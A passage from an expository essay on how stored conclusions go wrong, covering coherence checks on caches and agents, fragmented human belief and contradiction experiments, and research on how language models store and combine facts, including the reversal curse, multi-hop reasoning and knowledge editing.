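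Talking about some of their experiences made those experiences easier for these participants to recall, and they treated what they could recall as a fair sample. They did this even though they hadn't misrepresented anything or taken a position they needed to defend. The woman who praised her friend's poems might likewise remember the lines she praised and forget the ones she disliked. If she later judged the poems from memory, she would probably reach the same flattering verdict.

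### How well the remedies work

Yudkowsky advises people to imagine that a familiar idea has just occurred to them for the first time. Salamon and Rayhawk list possible strategies without recommending them. One is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice and asks people to picture their life as something they have just inherited from someone else. The experiments in which people judged their own arguments support the second approach, since people reasoned better when they thought an argument was a stranger's. Imagining a borrowed idea as one's own could even make a person less critical of it. But the participants really believed the argument came from someone else, and pretending may not work as well.

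Restating a claim in other words may force someone to think, because an answer stored under one phrase may not come to mind under another (a cache miss). For example, "love isn't rational" might become "people who choose a partner carefully choose no better than people who don't," which someone could investigate, though it may not be what the speaker meant. One reader suggested reversing a claim to see whether the opposite sounds equally plausible. Both methods can reveal that a person has no reasons ready, but neither supplies the reasons, and the evidence that they improve people's beliefs is indirect at best.

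Another remedy is to ask what produced a belief. One strategy Salamon and Rayhawk list is to treat a decision made for a small reward or social approval as if someone had forced it at gunpoint, and so as weak evidence of one's real views. This would help the woman only if she remembered why she praised the poems. If she had forgotten, she might invent a motive.

Their list also includes going back to the raw data and distrusting one's earlier conclusions. This is hard to do from memory because, as Conlon found, earlier conversations affect which data come to mind. Before his participants said which classes they would prefer to discuss, he warned half of them that they would later earn money for accurate beliefs about the whole list. The warning changed neither their preferences nor the effect of the conversations on their beliefs. A written record made at the time would be more useful than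 resolving to remember fairly.

A reader of *Cached Selves* proposed a "thought quarantine", in which people wait and test a new idea before adopting it. This suits beliefs that were false from the beginning, but waiting doesn't help without testing, as with the man with the chimney, who waited for years without testing his belief.

Trouche and colleagues found better support for asking other people for their arguments, at least for questions with demonstrable answers. The man told his story to acquaintances in a timber-framing class only after the demolition. If he had described his plan to them beforehand, one of them might have asked what would happen if the falling bricks caught on a beam.

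## Detecting contradictions among stored conclusions

People can sometimes find a mistake among their stored conclusions without asking anyone or rechecking the evidence, because some conclusions can't all be true. John Wentworth worked out a simple version of this idea in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), starting from the memoized Fibonacci program.

### A corrupted cache

Three consecutive entries in that program's cache should be 3, 5 and 8. Suppose a fault changes the 8 to 11. Each entry should be the sum of the two before it, and 3 + 5 isn't 11, so at least one of the three is wrong. Nobody has to look at the rest of the cache to see this. (Wentworth numbers these entries 4, 5 and 6, which doesn't fit his own starting values, but nothing in the argument depends on the numbering.)

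Wentworth calls a cache coherent when small groups of entries satisfy the relations that should hold between them. Computer engineers usually use "cache coherence" more narrowly, to mean that copies of the same data kept by several processors match.

One failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong, though neighbouring checks can help. If the next two entries are still 13 and 21, two more checks fail, because 5 + 11 isn't 13 and 11 + 13 isn't 21. The 11 is the only entry involved in all three failures, so it is the most likely error. But if the fault occurred before the program computed the later entries, the program would have used the 11 and stored 16, 27 and 43. Only one check would then fail, although every entry from the 11 onwards would be wrong.

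A cache can also pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If the first two entries are 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 1, the program will then store 4, 6, 10 and 16. The sums are all correct, but each entry is twice what it should be. Wentworth's guarantee therefore requires the first two entries to be right as well as every sum. In a cache of 101 entries, checking the 99 sums leaves only the first two entries to verify some other way.

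### The Bellman condition

Wentworth then considered caches that store how good a situation is. In his example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, using moves such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the final number earns points. The player can store, for each number at each turn, the best final score it can lead to. A move from 23 leads to 22, 23, 25 or 70, so the value stored for 23 at turn five should equal the highest value stored for those four numbers at turn six.

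This is the Bellman condition, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If V(s, t) is the value of being in situation s at time t, then

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the situations s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

At the end, when no steps remain, the value is simply what the outcome is worth.

A smaller example shows how a bad entry can mislead an agent. A hiker leaves a village and chooses a path three times before she arrives at a campsite. She cares only about which campsite she reaches.

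| Place | Where the paths lead | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Bridge or mill | 10 |
| Bridge | Quarry or farm | 6 |
| Mill | Farm or lake | 10 |
| Quarry | Campsites worth 4 and 2 | 4 |
| Farm | Campsites worth 6 and 3 | 6 |
| Lake | Campsites worth 10 and 1 | 10 |

With these values stored, she needs to look only one step ahead each time. She goes to the mill, then the lake, then the campsite worth 10.

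Suppose a friend raves about the bridge, and she stores a value of 12 for it. At the village she compares 12 with 10 and goes to the bridge. The best campsite she can reach from there is worth 6, so the bad entry loses her 4 points. She could have caught the error before leaving by comparing the bridge's 12 with the 4 and 6 she had stored for the quarry and the farm.

Wentworth thinks people often pick up bad values like this. They learn some stored values from reward and others from conversation, as when someone hears that broccoli is healthy and starts to value it. He points out that many popular ideas amount to "spreading the word about X is very good and important." People who absorb such an idea will spread it whether or not doing so serves anything else they want.

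An agent whose stored values fail the check can still make the best choice. If the hiker had stored 9 for the bridge, the entry would still be wrong, but she would take the best route because the mill's 10 would be higher. Wentworth therefore goes too far when he says that a system whose values fail the condition can't be maximizing the value of any final outcome.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good choice either. If the hiker hasn't heard that a flood has ruined the campsite by the lake, her values still satisfy the condition, but she follows them to a campsite she can't use.

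### Testing an agent without knowing its goal

The hiker's tastes determine the values of the campsites, and the map determines how the other values follow from them. A hiker who preferred the quarry's campsites might store different numbers, but the bridge's value should still equal the higher of the quarry's and the farm's. An observer who could read the stored values could therefore spot the 12 as an error without knowing which campsites the hiker likes.

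Usually an observer can see only what an agent does. Wentworth therefore asked whether any coherent set of values could lie behind a given policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Circular preferences are the classic case where the answer is no. Suppose an agent with a cookie always swaps it for a carrot, an agent with a carrot always swaps it for a pizza, and an agent with a pizza always swaps it for a cookie. If the agent chooses by stored value, then

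value of cookie > value of pizza > value of carrot > value of cookie,

which is impossible. If the agent may choose either way between equal values, the three can all be worth the same, but then the swaps achieve nothing.

The hiker's choices contain a similar conflict. From the village she goes to the bridge and ends up at the farm's better campsite. On another day she starts from the mill and goes to the lake, though she could have gone to the farm. Her choice at the mill implies that she values the lake's campsite at least as much as the farm's. Her choice at the village implies that she values the farm's at least as much as the lake's, because going to the mill would have taken her to the lake. Either she is indifferent between the two campsites, or her choices don't follow any ranking of them.

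In a follow-up, *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), Wentworth proved a general version. If a policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A when both are available, it can be optimal only if A and B have equal value. If chains of these equalities connect all final outcomes, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care how things turn out. One such policy is to always stay put in a world where every state can be reached from every other in one step. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is better, and this policy stays in every state, so all states must be equally good.

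Writers often explain the harm in circular preferences with an agent that keeps paying to switch between the same options. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis. A common reply is that real people would notice and stop. Wentworth's theorem concerns only which policies could be the best way to reach some final outcome, so it doesn't depend on taxi fares or on anyone exploiting the agent.

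Wentworth's theorem also differs from the theorems that *There are no coherence theorems* criticizes. That essay argues that none of the results usually cited shows that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse by the agent's own standards than another available one. Wentworth's theorem covers a simple setting in which only the final state matters, not agents in general, and the main objections to it concern how much that setting leaves out.

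### Objections to the test

One reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* pointed out that in some environments every policy passes the test. Without a path from the mill to the farm, nobody could see the hiker choose the lake over the farm, and her trip to the bridge would be consistent with liking the farm's campsite best. The test can find a conflict only when different routes give the agent a choice between the same things. If routes branch but never meet again, an observer can always suppose that the agent most wanted whatever it ended up with.

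The reader's example was a language model, which writes by adding one word or part of a word at a time. If each situation is the whole text so far, two different texts never become the same text, so every language model counts as coherent. The reader found this unsatisfying and suggested describing the environment differently, though that raises its own difficulties. The objection seems right, and it means that passing the test is evidence of coherent aims only if the agent had a real chance of failing in that environment.

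Another reader objected that agents can care about more than final outcomes. Someone may want to get out of debt and also to act with honour along the way. Experiences can also be pleasant or unpleasant in the moment. The hiker's value of 12 for the bridge would be correct if she enjoyed the walk from there to the farm enough to give it 6 points, since 6 + 6 = 12.

Wentworth had partly anticipated this. In general, an observer can make any stored values coherent by adding a reward for each step,

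reward for the step = value before it − value after it.

Wentworth set these rewards to zero because any set of values would pass the test if the observer could choose the rewards freely. Critics say that any behaviour maximizes something, and he replies that coherence concerns whether an agent maximizes something specific, such as the value of a final state. He concludes that an agent that fails the test but still maximizes something must have mainly short-range aims.

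That answers the objection that the test is empty, but it doesn't show that Bob has made a mistake. When his choices fail the test, an observer needs further evidence to tell whether he has a corrupted value or a sense of honour. The test applies whatever final outcome an agent wants, provided the agent wants only final outcomes.

Wentworth acknowledged that the first post also left out probability and approximation, but he expected the argument to survive in a weaker form. The follow-up explains how. An agent whose result is within a small amount ε of the best can have inconsistent preferences between A and B only if their values differ by no more than about ε. For example, the hiker loses very little if she switches between two campsites she likes almost equally.

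Chance is also easy to add when it affects only where a step leads, because the agent can compare the average values of the places each path might lead to. Uncertainty about the present situation is much harder to add, and Wentworth writes that it "completely destroys the proof." If the hiker is lost in fog and can't tell the bridge from the mill, her best choice depends on what she has seen so far as well as on where she is. Storing one value for each place no longer makes sense, because she may reasonably choose differently at the same spot on different days. Almost everyone who acts on stored conclusions is uncertain in this way, so the theorem doesn't yet apply to them.

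### Inconsistent beliefs as failed upkeep

In Wentworth's account of belief, an agent receives news and passes its effects along to the conclusions that depend on it. Most news affects few conclusions. A bird flying past an office window, for example, reveals nothing about the price of petrol. But if an update doesn't reach a cached conclusion that it should change, the agent ends up with inconsistent beliefs. When the agent notices, it may need a lot of further thought to sort them out.

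The woman who ate at Rosa's would be in this position if she believed three things:

- Rosa's is good now.
- The chef who cooked my meals has left.
- Rosa's is good only while that chef is cooking.

A truth maintenance system would have followed the recorded reasons from the chef's departure to the verdict. A coherence check works without those records, but only if someone compares the right beliefs. Any two of these three beliefs are compatible, so checking her beliefs in pairs would not reveal the contradiction.

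Unlike the Fibonacci program, which has a fixed rule for which three entries to compare, people have no rule for which beliefs to compare, since almost any fact could bear on any other. A person with only 100 beliefs has 161,700 groups of three, and some contradictions need four or more. Checking every combination of true and false for 100 statements, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods can avoid much of this work, but the philosopher Christopher Cherniak concluded in the 1980s that nobody could check a whole system of human beliefs for consistency. He argued that people need a small short-term memory where they can quickly search and compare a few items.

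*Agency and Coherence* takes a more optimistic view of local checks. People can't test a mathematical statement on every number, but their proofs can still agree with one another, because agents with limited resources can sometimes follow local rules that produce global coherence. This works when people derive each conclusion from earlier ones by a sound step, but the woman took no such step from the news about the chef to her opinion of Rosa's.

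### Fragmented belief

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not believe the obviously absurd combination of all three. According to Lewis, his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that he used in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction and another the railroad's, while both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never used them together.

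The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) develop this idea in *Fragmentation and information access* using what they call access tables, which list situations in which an agent might need information and the information available to the agent in each. Their example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden.

| What someone asks Jack | Information available to him |
|---|---|
| Which apartment does Beatrice Ogden live in? | She is the person in 23-H |
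| Who lives in 23-H? | Nothing relevant |

If we say simply that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we will expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't believe it, we will expect him to answer neither. With the table, we correctly predict both results. In cache terms, her name is a key to the information, but her apartment number isn't. Elga and Rayo compare this to the reverse phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s, which had the same listings as ordinary phone books but were sorted by number, so a hacker could quickly find out who had a given number.

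People can fail to find an answer they already know. Elga and Rayo ask for an English word ending in "mt". Most readers know how to spell "dreamt", but they can't use that knowledge for this task until they think of the word.

An access table doesn't specify whether an agent has stored its answers. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the seller keeps it in a warehouse or prints it to order. The same table could describe someone who retrieves a cached conclusion and someone who works it out fast. A table can therefore show where an agent's answers conflict, but not whether failed caching caused the conflict.

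### Why not require every obvious check?

It may seem reasonable to excuse people for missing distant contradictions but require them to avoid obvious ones. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this is impossible if each person has a single set of beliefs. Let q(A) be someone's confidence in a statement A. If A obviously implies B, the person should be at least as confident in B as in A. For a chain of obvious steps, this gives

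q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

The person must then be at least as confident in the last line as in the first, even if the chain is a thousand-line proof they have never seen. Similarly, if the first two entries in the Fibonacci cache are correct and every sum is done correctly, the hundredth entry is correct too.

Standard decision theory, as usually applied, treats agents as already certain of every logical truth, which leads to bad advice. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has carelessly left the answer on a note. Watson should obviously read the note, yet the theory implies that he would gain nothing from it.

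Elga and Rayo's solution is to give each row of the access table its own internally consistent set of probabilities. An agent acts on the row that fits its situation, and thinking can bring new information into use as the agent's attention moves. Someone working on the "mt" puzzle acts on one set of probabilities before "dreamt" comes to mind and on another afterwards. Elga and Rayo also let values differ between rows, so a person might want different things in different situations.

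The theory requires a choice about how finely to divide situations into the rows of a table. If the rows are too broad, the theory can't explain why Jack answers one question about his neighbour and not another. But a table with a row for every possible question only lists what people do, without explaining it. Elga and Rayo say that a good table balances the two, but they give no exact rule.

Other philosophers doubt that separate fragments are the whole explanation. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) considers someone who makes a chess move without realizing that it allows an easy checkmate. He argues that the player's problem is access rather than ignorance, and he considers fragmentation models promising but a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that explains limited access by how people process representations. The chess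 player may have every relevant fact in mind and still not have worked out what follows, in which case the problem would not be that the store is divided into fragments.

### Do people hold contradictory beliefs?

Contradictory beliefs are hard to demonstrate. One study reported that people who were more inclined to think Princess Diana was murdered also tended to be more inclined to think she had faked her own death. Later research found that this correlation came almost entirely from people who rejected both claims. Other studies found that people give different answers when asked the same question twice, but they used questions that most people answer by guessing, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States.

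In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo (2025) ran two preregistered experiments to look for contradictions that people held at the same time. They wanted cases in which participants learned nothing new between answers, weren't guessing, and later accepted that they had contradicted themselves.

In the first experiment, 500 participants each answered one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Another asked in which month officials certify the US presidential vote, on what date protesters stormed the Capitol in 2021, and what official event was taking place there at the time. Some participants answered in that order, while others answered in reverse and so had just recalled the relevant facts when they reached the question about whale hair or the month of certification.

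In the original order, 20.5% of participants contradicted themselves, compared with 8% in reverse order. The odds of a contradiction were about three times as high in the original order. Participants could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted those who did as inconsistent, which probably made the figures too low.

Participants then saw all three questions with their answers and could say which answers they wanted to change. About 23% of those who had answered in the original order changed something, compared with 10.7% of the others. Across both groups, the odds of a change were about seven times as high for participants who had contradicted themselves. Of the 83 people who made changes, 69.9% chose to change an answer that was part of a contradiction.

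Some apparent contradictions might come from a change in how people understand the question. For instance, people may agree that "all ducks lay eggs" when they are thinking about kinds of duck, then say that male ducks don't lay eggs. The second experiment, with 274 participants, therefore compared the original kind of question set with ambiguous sets like this one. Each participant answered one set of each kind, in the order that made contradictions more likely, and later explained why they had or hadn't changed their answers.

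| | Original kind | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who contradicted themselves | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of those, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of those, blamed how they read the question | 56% | 87% |

The large difference in blame suggests that many contradictions about whales and similar subjects were real. But more than half of the people who contradicted themselves on those questions blamed how they had read the questions. Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest estimate includes only participants who contradicted themselves, wanted to change an answer, and blamed the answer. They made up 8% of the sample, or about 22 people.

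### When people enforce consistency

Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people enforce consistency among beliefs that are in mind at the same time, instead of checking everything they believe. In cache terms, people notice a conflict when they happen to retrieve the conflicting entries together, and don't seem to compare a new entry with the whole store when they save it. They can miss a conflict even between entries they retrieve together, since 8% of participants contradicted themselves just after recalling the relevant facts.

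The effect of question order is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Someone who has never considered whether whales have hair can work out the answer after recalling that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair. That person hasn't repaired a contradiction between stored beliefs, because they had no stored belief about whale hair. In the original order, the same person might picture a smooth grey whale and answer "no". The changes people made afterwards are better evidence, because by then they had given conflicting answers and could see them all. However, the researchers had invited them to reconsider, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

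Sommer and Lombrozo acknowledge that their questions may reveal what people are disposed to believe when asked, rather than beliefs they had already considered. They think conflicting dispositions still count as inconsistency. That is a reasonable use of "belief", but a test of cached conclusions would have to show that participants had already reached their answers. For example, researchers could ask about whale hair one week and about mammals the next, then see whether people retrieved their earlier answers when asked both questions together.

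The results also count against some explanations of inconsistency. Few people have a motive to deny that whales have hair, so contradictions can evidently persist without wishful thinking or political loyalty. Sommer and Lombrozo also doubt that fragmentation explains them. If people divide their beliefs by topic, the facts about whales and mammals should be in the same fragment, and calling something a fragment adds nothing if each fragment contains only one statement. Elga and Rayo could answer that their tables divide information by task instead of topic, with one row for questions about whales and another for questions about mammals. But they would have to specify the rows before seeing how people answered, or the tables would only describe the results.

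## What a trained neural network stores and what it works out

When someone says that whales don't have hair, psychologists can't easily tell whether the person recalled that answer or worked it out on the spot. Language model researchers have a better chance of telling, because they can choose the text a model learns from and can read and change its internal numbers as it runs.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and send these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. One pass through the stack gives a prediction for the next token. Training sets the parameters, the numbers that determine what each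 layer does, and these normally stay fixed afterwards.

### Three ways to produce an answer

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother was Lula Hardaway. A network could produce her name in three ways:

1. It stores a direct link from "mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" to her name.
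2. It stores who sang the song and who Wonder's mother was, and combines the two facts in one pass.
3. It stores both facts but can combine them only by first writing "the singer is Stevie Wonder" and then reading that sentence in later passes.

Only the first way resembles a cached conclusion. The third is known as chain-of-thought reasoning.

The older distinction between explicit and implicit belief separates the first way from the other two. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) wanted an account of belief that suited computer programs better than the usual logic. According to a University of Oxford page titled *Levesque*, an agent has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes everything that follows logically from the explicit ones. In Levesque's logic, an agent can explicitly believe a statement, and that it implies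 a second, without explicitly believing the second.

Explicit beliefs in this sense are not the same as stored sentences, because someone who explicitly believes that it is Tuesday also explicitly believes that it is Tuesday or the moon is made of cheese. Implicit belief is broader. It covers Hardaway's name, whether the network needs one pass or twenty to produce it, and theorems the network could never prove. To predict what a network will answer, we need to know both whether the answer follows from its explicit beliefs and how much computation it takes to reach.

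The philosopher Daniel Dennett added a third category, tacit representation, in 1982. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator's circuits conform to the rules of arithmetic, but it finds 2 + 2 without looking up a stored answer or deriving one from stored rules, so it represents arithmetic tacitly. A calculator that used a lookup table would represent each sum explicitly.

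A network's ability to join two facts would be tacit in this sense, because the network need not contain an explicit statement of the rule for joining them. The facts themselves are harder to classify. We can point to the entry for 2 + 2 in a calculator's table, but a network uses the same parameters to store information and to compute.

### Why a network can't store everything

Suppose a network has to learn about 1,000 people, each with 20 relations to others in the group, such as mother, employer and dentist. That makes 20,000 single facts. A question about someone's mother's dentist uses two relations, and there are up to 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 questions like it. With three relations there are up to eight million.

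Those numbers are small for a modern network, but the real world has more people. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Picking out one person among ten million takes about 23 bits. If ten million people have 20 relations each, storing the single facts would take about 2.3 billion parameters, the two-step facts about 46 billion, and the three-step facts about 930 billion.

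A neural network probably runs out of facts in its training text before it runs out of space to store them. Many pages name Stevie Wonder's mother, but hardly anyone has written down who employs a particular dentist's sister. The network can't copy an answer that never appeared in the text, so it must derive most two-step facts or get them wrong.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues proposed a place where transformers might keep stored information. Leaving out minor terms, a feed-forward step computes

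output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the list of numbers for the current token. Training sets each key kᵢ and value vᵢ, which are also lists of numbers. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the token matches the key, and f usually turns negative matches into zero. If three keys match with strengths 3, 1 and −2, the output is three times the first value plus the second value, and the third value contributes nothing.

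Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that tend to come next. From a model with 16 layers and 4,096 keys per layer, they sampled 160 keys at random and collected the passages that matched each key most strongly. Human readers found at least one recognizable pattern for every one of these keys. Passages that matched keys in the lower layers often shared wording, such as the same last word, while those that matched keys in the upper layers more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

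These layers blended many entries, whereas a router with a cached port returns one. A typical token activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. Lookups also never missed, since every input matches some keys to some degree. The layer therefore has keys and values like a cache but behaves more like a fitted function.

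Researchers still use this description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer, and compares the layer's keys with the features that a newer method finds by training a second network. When people can interpret a key, they know which passages activate it. Researchers can test separately whether the model relies on that key to answer a given question, by changing the key.

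### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a network can learn a fact stated in one order and still fail to recall it when asked in the reverse order. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about made-up celebrities, some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others with the description first.

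A version of GPT-3 trained on descriptions followed by names supplied the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions in the test. When given the names and asked for the descriptions, it got 0.1% right. When the name had come first in training and the prompt began with the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming her son. Like Jack, who could find his neighbour's apartment from her name but not her name from the apartment, the network could retrieve stored facts more easily in one direction than the other.

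The usual training method helps explain this. The model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" trains it to get from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns this way, with GLM, which also learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A new training method that let Llama use text on both sides raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

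Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. When they trained a model on both the original text and a reversed version that kept names and other chosen phrases intact, it became much better at answering reversed questions.

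The failure seems to be one of retrieval more than logic. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* found that models could match a description to a name when the prompt contained both, as in a multiple-choice question, provided the name had come first in training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models handled reversals better when they read the facts in the prompt than when they had learned them in training. When "B" is already in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall it.

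Newer models are hard to test with famous examples, because the fact about Mary Lee Pfeiffer now appears in both directions in so many articles about the reversal curse. A 2025 study of LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words in any order, used pairs of lines from Chinese poems instead. GPT-4o supplied the next line about 83% of the time and the previous line about 34% of the time. LLaDA's two scores were only about six points apart, and it did better than GPT-4o at supplying previous lines. The problem therefore persisted after GPT-4, and it depends a good deal on the training method.

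A model that reasons in writing can sometimes recover a fact it can't retrieve directly. If it can recall a director's films but not a film's director, it might list directors and check each one's films. This method fails if the list omits the right director, just as someone who can spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of a word ending in "mt".

### Two facts in one pass

Yang and colleagues tested whether models combine stored facts without writing anything down by examining each step separately. First, they tested whether mentioning "the singer of 'Superstition'" increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder. They then increased that recall and tested whether the model made better use of its stored information about his mother.

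For some types of relation, there was evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step and moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model reasoned through the steps of a question, because it may have taken a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the games. But her name appears beside "United States" on many pages, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about the Olympics.

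The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that models could answer by guessing. They then looked at cases where a model knew both single facts. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the missing link was a country, but about 5% of the time when it was a year, as with Johansson. A general procedure for joining any two facts shouldn't depend so heavily on the kind of link between them.

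The order of the layers may explain some of the failures. A model has to identify Stevie Wonder before it can look up his mother, and if it identifies him in too late a layer, the layers that store his mother's name may already have run. Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) tested this by copying a token's numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the pass again. For up to 66% of the two-step questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is probably too high because they tried many copies per question, but the result suggests that models sometimes have both facts and too few layers left to use the second. Writing "Stevie Wonder" down solves this problem because the next pass then starts with his name at the first layer.

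Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in a small transformer they trained on an invented world of 2,000 things, with 20 facts about each. Long after the network had memorized its training examples, it learned to answer two-step questions that were not among them. But it never learned to combine facts that it had seen only on their own and not in any two-step example.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network and proposed a reason. Facts that the network had used as second steps were available in the upper layers, where second steps happen, while other facts were available only in the lower layers. In effect, the network needed two copies of a fact to use it as both a first step and a second step.

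Each additional reasoning step also makes a question harder to learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four steps. The models learned to answer all of them without writing out the steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Teaching the shorter questions first reduced the need for extra data but did not eliminate it.

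Recent large models answer multi-step questions much better than their predecessors. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, because Tesla died at 86). GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got about 60%, so the 2024 finding that size didn't improve the second step no longer holds for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro also got roughly a third of the three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four steps.

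### The Texas step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku during two-step reasoning. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin".

Individual units in a neural network usually have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used the method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained an easier-to-interpret replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, with 30 million features, many of which became active for one recognizable concept, such as Texas. They could then trace which features activated which others as the model produced an answer. For this prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour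 "Austin".

The replacement only approximates the real model, so the researchers tested the result by changing the features' activity in the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

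A memorized link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would not explain the answer "Sacramento", so the result is good evidence that the model looked up the capital of whichever state was active in the middle of the pass. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both retrieval and derivation on the same question. In Logan's theory of practice, people do something similar, using memory and calculation in parallel.

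The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Some of the agreement between their diagrams and their tests is automatic, because the way they make a change guarantees certain effects in the earlier layers. They give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, which are not guaranteed in this way. The Texas step shows that a commercial model from 2024 can combine two facts in one pass, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

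### Edits that stop short

When an answer follows from two facts, changing one of those facts in a network should change the answer if the network derives it from them, but leave the old answer in place if the network stores it separately. Researchers can test this with methods for editing a model's knowledge, some of which treat a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory and rewrite the value for a particular subject.

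In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts it implies. For example, if an editor adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They built a set of about 5,000 edits with checks of this kind and found that the leading editing methods often failed to update the implied facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the parameters worked best, which is one reason to keep notes outside the network.

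An edit can fail to update an implied fact even if the model never stored that fact. Wang's network stored some facts in two places, so if an editor changed only the lower copy, the second step of a derivation would still use the old one. An edit can also fail because the model can use the new fact in only one direction, as with the facts about Daphne Barrington. A truth maintenance system can use its recorded reasons to trace everything that depends on a changed fact. A network keeps no such record, so the editor has no list of what else to change.

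Edits can also affect knowledge they were not meant to change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces these side effects mainly to overlaps in how the model represents different things. We would expect this from a fitted function because the same parameters contribute to many answers, just as one wrong square root moved the whole line in the earlier example.

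The problem was still open in 2026. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds to a growing list of methods. It cites one work that spreads an edit along chains of logical rules and another, also from 2026, that tries to predict an edit's ripple effects.

### A table inside the network

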